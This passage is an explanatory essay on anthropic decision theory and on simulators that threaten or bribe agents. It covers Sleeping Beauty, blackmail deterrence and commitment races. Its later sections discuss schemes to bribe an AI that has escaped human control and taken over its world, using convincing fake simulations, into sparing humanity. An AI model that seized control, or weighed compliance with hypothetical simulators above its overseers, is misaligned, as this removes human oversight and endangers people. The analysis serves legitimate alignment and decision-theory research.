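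Armstrong illustrates the theory with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Sleeping Beauty to sleep. If the coin lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give heads when she wakes? *Halfers* say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. *Thirders* say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

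Armstrong asks instead how much she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she adds up the gains and losses from all her awakenings. A policy of buying at price *x* is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac{3}{2}x$$

and she should pay up to two thirds of a pound, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average result per awakening, the factor of 2 disappears. The policy is worth ½ − *x*, and she should pay at most 50p, as a halfer would.

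A selfish agent can end up paying either price. Suppose tails creates two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and heads creates only one of them, each equally likely. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about one physical person, she gives no weight to a world that contains only Snow White, and she pays up to two thirds of a pound. If she instead identifies with whichever woman exists on heads, because the two are psychologically identical, she pays at most 50p.

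A simulator gains more by running extra copies if the agent adds up rewards than if it averages them. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator ran 999 copies, and each copy's reward is worth *v*. An agent that adds up rewards values the policy of handing over at 0.001 × 999*v*, and this doubles if the number of copies doubles. An agent that averages over its instances values the policy at no more than 0.001*v*, however many copies there are.

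Armstrong uses the same distinction to explain Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists are about to test which of two theories is true, one of which implies a far larger universe. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because the larger universe would contain a trillion trillion times as many philosophers having this same thought, and is therefore almost certainly the real one. In Armstrong's theory, a philosopher who cares about all the others should bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, even without being confident that it is real, because if it is, a trillion trillion times as many philosophers will win. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds.

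### When the simulation matters more

Stake weighting doesn't protect an agent that wants only the reward its own instance receives, such as an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. In the original example, this agent would give in however much was at stake in the base world. Matolcsi has no good answer for selfish people either, and suspects that caring about "this me" but not about one's copies may be incoherent. A person could coherently care more about others the more similar they are to that person, but would then care a great deal about copies.

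It also fails if the simulators have a huge universe. Suppose their resources are a million times what the original could control. With about two millionths of those resources, they could give each of the 999 copies 0.2 units of real value, enough to make both kinds of agent hand over. Matolcsi accepts that a choice in a very large simulation can matter more than one in a small base world. But if huge universes exist, choosing well as an original in one of them matters even more, so Matolcsi thinks base realities still outweigh simulations overall. This answer works only if the agent could be such an original, given its evidence, so it doesn't help an agent whose observations could occur only in a small base world or in a simulation of one.

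The bribe can reasonably be called a fair deal, because the simulators would give about 200 units in total for something the agent values at 100. A threat isn't a fair deal, because the simulator gives the agent nothing. But if the agent regards the punishment of each copy as a real loss of 0.2, stake weighting implies that it should hand over what the simulator wants, just as it did for the reward.

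Sometimes a copy's choice matters more even though nobody rewards or punishes the copy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one, which contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that makes its prediction by simulating the agent. The simulated instance can affect only whether the predictor fills the opaque box, so its taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more than its taking both, while for the original, taking one box is worth $1,000 less. If each instance cares about what the original receives, a causal decision theorist that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original expects to gain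 $499,500 by taking only the opaque box instead of both. Stake weighting therefore leads the agent to act as if it were inside the simulation.

### Updating on one's own existence

Stake weighting gave the updateful and updateless agents the same answer when both were sure the copies existed. They can disagree when they are unsure whether the copies exist. The thirders' reasoning generalises to the *self-indication assumption*, under which an agent favours possible worlds in proportion to how many instances with its evidence they contain. An agent whose evidence the copies would share therefore considers a world full of copies more probable.

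Suppose the prior chance that the copies exist is one in a thousand, and each simulated reward is really worth 1. An updateless agent values keeping control at 100 and handing over at 0.001 × 999, or 0.999, so it keeps control. An agent that follows the self-indication assumption raises the probability of the copies' world to about one half, because that world has a thousand instances of the agent instead of one. If it is also an evidential decision theorist, it treats handing over as evidence that all 999 copies would do the same. It therefore counts the copies in both the probability and the payoff, values handing over at about 0.5 × 999, or 500, and gives up control.

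A causal decision theorist with the same beliefs counts them once. It thinks it is about equally likely to be the original or a copy, compares 50 with 0.5, and keeps control. The ratio is again 100 to 1, which reflects a general result. Building on a proof by Piccione and Rubinstein, Cooper and colleagues show that when an agent's choice has non-causal effects only through exact copies, the policy that looks best in advance is always one that a causal decision theorist with thirder beliefs could follow.

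Such an agent could also follow a worse policy. Suppose a driver's route has two identical junctions, and at the second the driver can't remember passing the first. Turning off at the first is worth 1, at the second 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who expects to turn off at every junction has no reason to drive past the current one, since that would only lead to turning off at the next. An updateless driver compares whole policies and so drives past both.

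Cooper and colleagues extend the result to many predictors that are not exact copies. They also find that in some problems where a predictor's behaviour jumps suddenly as the agent's policy changes, no reasonable beliefs about being a copy will lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy. A simulator that acted only when the chance of compliance passed a fixed threshold would produce such a jump.

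Critics usually conclude from the double counting that an agent should give up either evidential decision theory or updating on its own existence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) argues that the agent can keep both. The usual objection is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. A few extra cents make each bet slightly better than fair in her view. She is a thirder, so when she wakes she gives tails a probability of 2/3, and as an evidential decision theorist she expects to win the second bet twice if the coin lands tails. She therefore accepts it, and ends up about $5 poorer however the coin lands.

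DiGiovanni replies that the loss depends on which choices are open to her. If she can bind herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she wakes up with good reason to think tails more likely, and the second bet is favourable given that belief. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday, giving weight to a coin toss outcome that never happened. On this view, the second bet isn't a mistake when she takes it, even though the two bets together lose money.

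DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs to get good betting results. The double counting arises only for an agent that follows evidential decision theory, or something like it, and cares about its other instances. An agent that changed its beliefs to avoid double counting would have to revise its view of how many copies exist whenever it became more selfish or less sure of its decision theory. Refusing to update doesn't always prevent Dutch books either. Conitzer describes a case where an evidential decision theorist that doesn't update in this way still takes bets that guarantee a loss, because it makes the same choice in situations that differ only in irrelevant details.

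There is also a direct argument for updating. The probability that an agent observes *x* in world *w* can be split into two factors:

$$P(\text{I observe }x\mid w)=P(\text{I exist}\mid w)\times\frac{\text{number of observers of }x\text{ in }w}{\text{number of observers in }w}$$

The fraction assumes that the agent, if it exists, is equally likely to be any observer in *w*. If its chance of existing is proportional to the number of observers, the number of observers cancels out and the self-indication assumption follows. If it was certain to exist, it should favour worlds where a larger share of observers see *x*. A commenter complained that DiGiovanni doesn't argue for the assumption that the agent is equally likely to be any observer. DiGiovanni calls the assumption plausible, has some sympathy for not updating, and concedes that someone who treats "choose what looked best in advance" as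 a basic principle isn't making an error.

Another commenter pointed out that agents able to modify themselves would often have reason to become updateless, so most later agents would no longer update on their own existence. DiGiovanni answered that they should adopt the probabilities they have when they make the change, which reflect all their earlier updates. Whether a simulator succeeds could therefore depend on when the agent makes the change. If the evidential agent in the example became updateless only after raising the probability of the copies to one half, it would keep one half as its prior and still value handing over control at 500 and keeping it at 100.

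## Does a policy of refusal stop threats from being made?

The calculations so far assume that the simulator runs 999 copies whatever the agent is like. But a simulator that can predict a refusal has no reason to use computing power on a threat, so an agent that predictably refuses may never suffer the punishment it was willing to risk. This is the deterrence argument for refusing, and its best-known versions are about ordinary blackmail.

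### Two blackmail letters

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *mechanical blackmail* problem, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program herself. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay.

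A causal or evidential decision theorist who gets the blackmail letter pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. A functional decision theorist compares its decision function's two possible responses to a letter. If the response is to pay, the blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, she foresees that too and sends nothing. The agent therefore refuses, and with a perfect predictor it never gets a letter. Causal and evidential decision theorists can see this advantage and would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

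Refusal can still be the better policy if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a probability of 0.0009 that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so the agent refuses even with the letter in its hand. If the error rate is above 0.1%, paying is cheaper and the same agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, but that would cost a refuser only $110, so the figure looks like a slip.)

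*XOR blackmail* involves no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. The predictor explains all this in the letter. An evidential decision theorist pays, because someone who gets the letter and pays can be sure the house has no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the prior chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying costs $990 more on average than a policy of refusing, and the house is infested just as often.

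Refusers still get this letter whenever they have termites, but the predictor earns nothing by sending it. A simulator would find it hard to use this trick on the original agent, because the trick depends on choosing who receives the letter, and the simulator can make that choice only for its copies.

### The same argument with copies

The original agent gets no message from a simulator and can only infer that it is being threatened. If its policy is to comply, it may give up its resources to a simulator that never ran any simulations.

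The simulator may also have no way to predict the agent except by running it. It then needs at least one copy, and if that copy refuses, the simulator learns that the original will refuse too. It can save computing resources by stopping there, without running the other 998 copies or punishing anyone. Refusal then removes the reason to punish, although it doesn't prevent the first simulation.

Suppose that an agent loses 100 units of utility if it complies and 200 if the threat is carried out, where the 200 includes how bad the agent considers the punishment of the copies. An agent that has updated on being threatened complies, because it loses less that way.

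An agent choosing a policy must also consider how often each policy attracts threats. Suppose a fraction *q* of simulators, called committed simulators, threaten the agent whatever its policy is. The others predict the agent's policy and threaten it only if it would comply. If they predict perfectly, an agent that complies loses 100, because every simulator threatens it. An agent that refuses is threatened only by the committed simulators and loses 200*q* on average, or 20 when *q* is 0.1. Refusing is therefore better whenever *q* is below one half.

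Now suppose the predicting simulators are wrong 10% of the time, so that they threaten a tenth of refusers and overlook a tenth of compliers. With *q* still at 0.1, the expected costs are:

| Policy | From committed simulators | From predicting simulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 = 18 | 38 |
| Comply | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 | 91 |

If the error rate is ε, refusing is better when

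$$2q+3(1-q)\varepsilon<1$$

If *q* is 0.1, refusing remains the better policy until the predictors are wrong almost 30% of the time. If they are wrong 10% of the time, refusing remains better until *q* reaches about 0.41.

If the agent thinks simulators are unlikely to exist, both totals shrink by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change. An agent that complied on suspicion alone would do worse than the table shows, because it would also comply when there were no simulators.

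Refusal does well here partly because the punishment is only twice as bad as complying. If it were a hundred times as bad, the agent should refuse only if compliers attracted more than a hundred times as many threats as refusers. Even with perfect predictors, *q* would have to be below 1%. For the same reason, the victim of mechanical blackmail can tolerate an error rate of only 0.1%, since the harm there is a thousand times the payment. A simulator that can make its punishments much worse with little extra effort is therefore more likely to get even an updateless agent to comply.

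### What kind of simulator can an agent deter?

The mechanical blackmailer is unusually easy to deter because she loses so much if her threat fails. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so starting the program makes sense only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. A simulator might lose almost nothing from a failed threat. If the resources needed to run and punish the copies are worth a millionth as much to the simulator as the original's obedience, the threat is worth making whenever the chance of obedience is above one in a million. To deter such a simulator, the agent would have to be almost certain to refuse, and the simulator would have to know it. So when punishment takes few resources, simulators that respond to incentives behave much like committed ones.

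A refuser also needs to be easy to predict. Being unpredictable helps in many conflicts, and one LessWrong commenter suggests that an agent could base its choice on obscure details of its own past, or on quantum randomness, to defeat anyone trying to simulate it. An agent that chose its response to threats this way would lose the benefit of refusing, because the simulator couldn't tell it from an agent that might give in.

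Whether refusal deters a simulator may also depend on how the simulator makes its prediction. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. It might know only that the Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, an agent following it would treat this as a statistical pattern that doesn't depend on its decision. The agent would then choose as a causal decision theorist does, and in a blackmail case it would pay. A simulator that used general facts about types of agent to decide which ones were worth copying might therefore be harder to deter than one that ran the agent to see what it would do.

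Finally, a policy of refusal prevents threats only if the simulator cares whether they work. A committed simulator would inflict the harm even if it expected a refusal, so the harm isn't strictly a threat in the sense used here. A copy facing the punishment can't tell whether it comes from a committed simulator or from one making a threat in that sense.

### What game theorists have proved

Most of these arguments are informal, but there are theorems about a related situation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its move before choosing a reply. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the simulator's first in each pair:

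| | Other player picks L | Other player picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator picks U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator picks D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with L whatever the simulator picks, so it picks L. The simulator's best reply is D, which gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. Now suppose the simulator always simulates the other player and then makes its best reply. The other player gets 1 if it picks L, because the simulator replies with D, and 2 if it picks R, because the simulator replies with U. It therefore picks R, and the simulator gets only 1, which is less than it would get if it couldn't simulate.

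Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulator gains a little just by simulating, it always simulates. The simulated player then in effect commits to a move first, and the simulator adapts to it. The deterrence argument relies on the same advantage of moving first, since the agent's policy of refusal acts as the first move and the simulator adapts by not threatening. When simulating would reduce the simulator's payoff too much, it never simulates, and the game is the same as it would be without simulation.

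Simulation helps both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Simulation can harm both players if cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private.

In the paper's example of such a game, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, she and the company share a profit of $50,000, but if it cheats, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to cheat and walks away. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the AI cheats 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On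 average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If the price doubled, the AI would cheat 14% of the time and Alice would simulate it as often as before. Some mistakes are therefore to be expected when prediction costs money, because it isn't worth checking every time. A simulator might likewise save money by threatening some agents without finding out whether they refuse.

These results assume that only one player can simulate the other, that the simulation is always right, and that the simulated player either doesn't find out about it or can't react. They also assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, so it never carries out a threat that is no longer worth carrying out. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. In the worked game, the best-reply assumption amounts to setting *q* to zero. Their simulations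 are used only for prediction, and nothing happens to the simulated instance afterwards, whereas a simulator threat depends on what will happen to that instance.

### Who commits first?

The agent commits to refusing so that simulators will adapt to its policy. A simulator could try the same strategy by committing to punish every refuser, without first checking what the agent will do, so that the agent adapts instead.

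*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could become a race. It uses "consequentialist" for an agent that chooses only by expected consequences, regardless of whether its present options result from someone's earlier bad behaviour. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

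Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and the one that commits before learning what the other will do has moved "first", regardless of clock time. A simulator and its target can therefore race to commit although they never exchange a signal and may live billions of years apart. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, and thinks consequentialists have strong reasons to do it early.

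Both sides may commit before either has learned about the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and they end up in all-out war. An agent that refuses threats has the same problem, because the simulator may use a different rule for telling a threat from a reasonable demand.

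Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents can make this mistake, because the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they have thought enough to see the danger. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't bind themselves for life by editing their own code. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

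These arguments bear on the size of *q*, which nobody has estimated. Kokotajlo later argued that committing to exploit others is attractive if most of them give in, but wasteful and dangerous if many have defences. If so, *q* should be lower where refusal is common, and each refuser would benefit from others refusing too. A commenter objected that would-be exploiters reason just as refusers do. Both think they will lose bargaining power unless they commit, and both may avoid reconsidering for the same reason. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them but can still be hurt. The commenter thought such aggressive commitments would probably be rare, since an agent would need to have very little to lose before making one.

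In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a simple defence against acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until you have made your own commitment. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks it might work in a more limited way, by stopping a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

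Other researchers hope to make failed bargaining less harmful through *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise be. For example, both sides might agree that a threatener will carry out any failed threat in a harmless substitute form. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for this work in April 2026.

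### Deciding in advance what to respond to

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that agents can't avoid these races by being updateless. Soto's example is a player in Chicken who plans to find out what the other player will do and to be aggressive only if the other is not. If the other player learns of this plan, it will be aggressive and win. The other player can control the first player's action because that action depends on its own. But a player that ignores what the other does risks a crash it could have avoided.

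Soto argues that letting the agent learn everything first and then decide which information to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has made the decision in advance, from its prior. No single rule for making the decision works for all the beliefs an agent might have.

The worked game has the same difficulty. If the agent's policy is to find out *q* and comply when it is above one half, simulators that foresee this have a reason to commit. If enough of them do, *q* passes one half and the agent gives in. If the agent instead refuses without finding out *q*, and *q* is 0.9, then with perfect predictors it loses 180, when it would have lost 100 by complying.

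Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because its policy already covers how to respond to whatever it learns. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn safely in this sense. But the agent's prior determines which of its actions should depend on what it learns, and the prior can be wrong. Agents with different priors may also adopt policies that clash. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

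Wei Dai, replying to Soto's post, defended one reason for wanting to be updateless. Some philosophers favour *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts what it will later want to do and makes only plans it will keep. Dai pointed out that before Omega tosses the coin in the counterfactual mugging, such an agent would rewrite itself, if it could, into one that pays, so it wouldn't choose to keep its own decision theory. The same would be true of an agent that expects to give in to blackmail and would rather be one that refuses.

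This doesn't show how an updateless agent could win a commitment race, and Dai doesn't claim to know. In a discussion with Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai thought the answer might be that everyone races as cleverly as they can, or mixes racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution would need to look like.

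One participant in the discussion of Soto's post proposed, as a compromise, that an agent update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so there would be less pressure to commit before others do. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and thought other agents might exploit anyone who tried. The compromise seems especially weak against distant simulators, because the original agent can learn about their commitments only by reasoning. If it updates on its calculations, it would treat those commitments as fixed and might comply.

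*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with agents that make commitments before they have thought of everything relevant. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it adds the possibility to its prior and uses the revised prior to reconsider its commitments. An agent that had never thought of simulators could then ask what it would have committed to if it had considered them from the start. Soto regards this as a way to find safer commitments, but thinks the trade-off remains.

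### What if the threat has already been made?

Many philosophers think that refusing is plainly wrong once the threat has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks the reader to imagine facing ruin unless they make a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people's choices extremely reliably but can make mistakes, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. The victim has already received the demand, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," even though someone who refuses would probably not have received it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

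MacAskill gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. MacAskill argues that this violates a principle any decision theory should respect, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

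An updateless agent replies that applying the principle means judging its policy by the one case where the policy does badly. An agent with a policy of taking Right pays $100 practically every time, while one with a policy of taking Left burns to death once in a trillion trillion times. Even if burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the average loss from taking Left is a trillionth of a dollar. The same reasoning applies to Schwarz's victim if the blackmailer's errors are rare enough.

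A commenter on Schwarz's argument adds that the person holding the letter may not be the real victim. If the blackmailer makes predictions by imagining or simulating what the victim would do, the imagined victim also faces a demand. A victim who refuses probably exists only in the prediction, since a reliable blackmailer sends the real victim a letter only after predicting that they will pay. This reply is much less comforting to the target of a simulator threat, because the (simulated) target is the one punished, whereas nothing bad happens to the simulated person in MacAskill's example.

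The critics can accept that it is better to be someone who refuses, but they deny that this makes refusing right once the threat has arrived. MacAskill distinguishes between judging acts and judging other things, such as characters or decision procedures, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear which they mean when they say that their theory gets the most utility. According to Schwarz, someone who has already received a blackmail demand does better by paying, and refusers do better only if we also count the demands they never receive. An engineer designing an agent should count those, but even the engineer might choose a different design if someone were punishing functional decision theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case as unfair, because they claim an advantage only in problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem itself.

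Schwarz also suggests that the engineer could get the benefits of refusal by building a causal decision theorist that would rather suffer than let a blackmailer win. In the worked game, an agent that valued defiance at more than 100 would prefer to refuse even after the threat had arrived. A simulator would have as little reason to threaten it as to threaten an updateless refuser, so an agent doesn't need to be updateless to deter threats. But this agent would keep refusing even if nearly all simulators were committed to punishing refusal, whereas an updateless agent that expected this from its prior would comply.

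## When would an updateless agent still accept a bribe?

A simulator has no reason to threaten or bribe an agent that always refuses. The agent benefits from avoiding the threats but misses out on the bribes. An updateless agent therefore has no general reason to refuse bribes. It accepts if, under its prior, it expects to do better with a policy of accepting than with a policy of refusing.

The original agent gives up resources in the base world but never receives the reward, which goes to its copies or buys something the agent values in the simulator's universe. Similarly, a person who pays Omega $100 after tails gets nothing back, because the $10,000 was available only on heads. An agent that refused every bribe because the original gets nothing back would also have to refuse to pay Omega.

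### Telling a bribe from a threat

A designer who wants an agent to refuse all threats but judge bribes on their merits needs a way to tell them apart. The distinction depends on the *baseline*, which is what the simulator would otherwise have done. Suppose a simulator gives every copy of the agent that complies a long and pleasant life, and runs every copy that refuses for one day before switching it off. A refusing copy has lived a day longer than if the simulator had never run it, so the long life looks like a bribe. But it has lived much less than if the simulator had run it and made no demands, so switching it off looks like carrying out a threat.

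The relevant baseline for deterrence is what the simulator would do if it expected a refusal. The AI researcher Nate Soares similarly treats an offer as a threat if nobody would bother to make it to an agent that refuses, and the agent would have been better off without it. Nobody would bother to bribe a refuser either, so in practice only the second condition distinguishes a threat from a bribe.

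Whether an updateless agent accepts a bribe can depend on how it counts its copies. Suppose the original has 100 units and loses 10 by complying. The simulator runs 999 copies and gives 10 units to each copy that complies and 1 unit to each that refuses.

| What the agent cares about | No copies exist | All instances refuse | All instances comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over all instances | 100 | 1,099 | 10,080 |
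| Average per instance | 100 | 1.1 | 10.1 |

An agent that adds up its instances' rewards gains from the offer whether or not it complies, so the offer is a bribe. An agent that averages the rewards would much prefer that the simulator had never run any copies, but once they exist, it does better by complying than by refusing. For this agent, the same offer works as a threat, although nobody suffers.

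An updateless agent doesn't need the two labels, because it compares what would happen under each policy. But it needs to know what the simulator would do to an agent that refuses, and it can't observe this. The simulator can also make the baseline worse. For example, it might run unhappy copies of many agents and offer to make them happy if they comply. If it would run the unhappy copies anyway, the relief is a real benefit and may be worth complying for. If it runs them only because agents comply to get relief, a policy of refusal would stop it. The copies of a complying agent would have the same experiences in both cases.

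### Promising planets to a merciful AI

Some people hope to use this kind of offer to persuade an AI that has escaped human control to leave people alive. The AI is meant to spare them because it may be in a simulation run by people who will judge what it does. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on the SL4 message board in 2007.

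In Matolcsi's version, the simulators are humans who built a superintelligent AI that shares their aims and then settled a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the humans could use real planets under a fake night sky.

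When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators check whether it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, leaves the humans otherwise unharmed, and alters its own code so that it will let the humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or tries before altering its code to find out whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a server to run on.

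An AI that has really taken over a base world faces the same choice. Suppose it wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in a simulation. Let *p* be the prior weight of worlds where successful humans run such a simulation, and suppose there is one AI in each kind of world. The AI should spare the Earth when

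$$10p>1-p$$

which holds when *p* is above one eleventh, or about 9%. If successful humans concluded that their chances had been worse than that, they could promise more planets.

An updateful AI has to alter its code early, because it would have no reason to keep the bargain once it knew it was in base reality. An updateless AI that accepted the bargain from its prior would keep it even then. The number of simulations also matters less to an updateless AI, which values a million simulations that give it ten planets each as highly as one that gives it ten million planets. Matolcsi would still run many, in case the AI updates on the chance that it is in one of them.

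The bribe may have to be worth more than a planet, because leaving the Earth habitable could delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable universe unreachable. Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth per year after allowing for rival civilisations that are also expanding, and thinks enough people alive today care about their families' survival for humanity to compensate the AI.

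Matolcsi also tries to keep the offer from being a threat. For an AI that cares only about its own survival, the simulators would guarantee survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human aims. They would give it a 50% chance if it only spared the humans, and up to 25% if it did neither. That last chance is above zero partly so that every simulated AI gains by existing, whatever it decides. But this may not be enough because, as the table above shows, an AI that cares about the average fate of its instances could prefer not to have been simulated. Soares objects that a sensible AI of this kind would treat the offer as a threat and ignore it.

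### Could the successful humans afford it?

In 2022 Soares argued against several similar schemes. He said present-day humans can't build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence, can't get half the universe from an AI by offering it less than half, and can't compensate it with resources it has just given them. Matolcsi agrees with all this, but asks for only one planet and would compensate the AI with resources from worlds where humans succeeded.

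Soares doubted that those worlds carry enough weight. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20% of the branches, because one outcome may be nearly certain without our knowing which. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful branches have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight. Trading away all the matter in those branches would then hardly secure one star for the others.

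Matolcsi replied that the successful humans could come from branches that split off long ago, perhaps 200 years, or from other civilisations much like ours. Soares agreed that small random events affect the outcome far more if they happen earlier. But those more distant civilisations would have many more doomed worlds to rescue, and so fewer resources for each.

Soares also thought that the successful humans would struggle to work out which AIs to pay. Their failed counterparts might have built an AI that wanted paperclips, giant gold obelisks, or any of a vast number of other things. If the simulators spread their payments over many AIs that no real civilisation would build, each real AI could expect very little. An AI with a plausible history might even conclude that it was probably real, because the simulators could simulate only a tiny fraction of the histories they could imagine.

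Matolcsi answered that the AI would find it just as hard to tell which histories were realistic. Soares gave way while the two were working out the terms of a bet for judges to settle. The simulators could get a realistic sample without guessing if they watched for real life evolving in their own region of space and waited until it was about to launch a dangerous AI. Soares also accepted, with some conditions, that AIs should take the deal even if the simulators' guesses were much less accurate, provided the simulations were convincing.

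The humans might not keep their promise to pay. Wei Dai pointed out that nobody today can bind their descendants, and compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books and action figures. A commenter replied that the AI wouldn't know whether they would pay either, and would still take the deal if it thought there was a 50% chance they would. In the example above, a 50% chance would halve the expected payment to five planets and raise the break-even weight from one eleventh to one sixth.

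The AI may also get other offers. One commenter suggested that an AI that had conquered its universe could run a huge number of simulations of its own early life, so that its younger self would expect to be in one of them and feel free to ignore the humans' wishes. Matolcsi thought this would fail because running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the promised rewards. Some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to keep one. Other commenters expected many civilisations to make offers to any AI that was open to them.

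In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes teaching AIs "Simulation Theology", a constructed worldview in which a higher being runs our universe to train humanity. In this worldview, the being may end the universe, along with any AI inside, if humanity stops being useful. Habdank describes experiments that could test whether this makes AIs behave better, but reports no results.

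### How the price depends on the prior

Suppose a simulator offers 2,000 units for a sacrifice of 100. The agent's prior gives weight *p* to worlds where the simulator exists and will pay, and the rest to worlds where nobody will. Accepting is worth 2,000 where the simulator pays, after subtracting whatever the agent gives up there, and costs 100 everywhere else. For an offer *B* and a sacrifice *c*, an updateless agent accepts when

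$$pB>(1-p)c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{B+c}$$

With these figures the break-even weight is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%.

| Prior weight of the simulator's worlds | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 99.9 | Refuse | 99,900 |
| 1% | 20 | 99 | Refuse | 9,900 |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | Accept | 1,900 |
| 10% | 200 | 90 | Accept | 900 |
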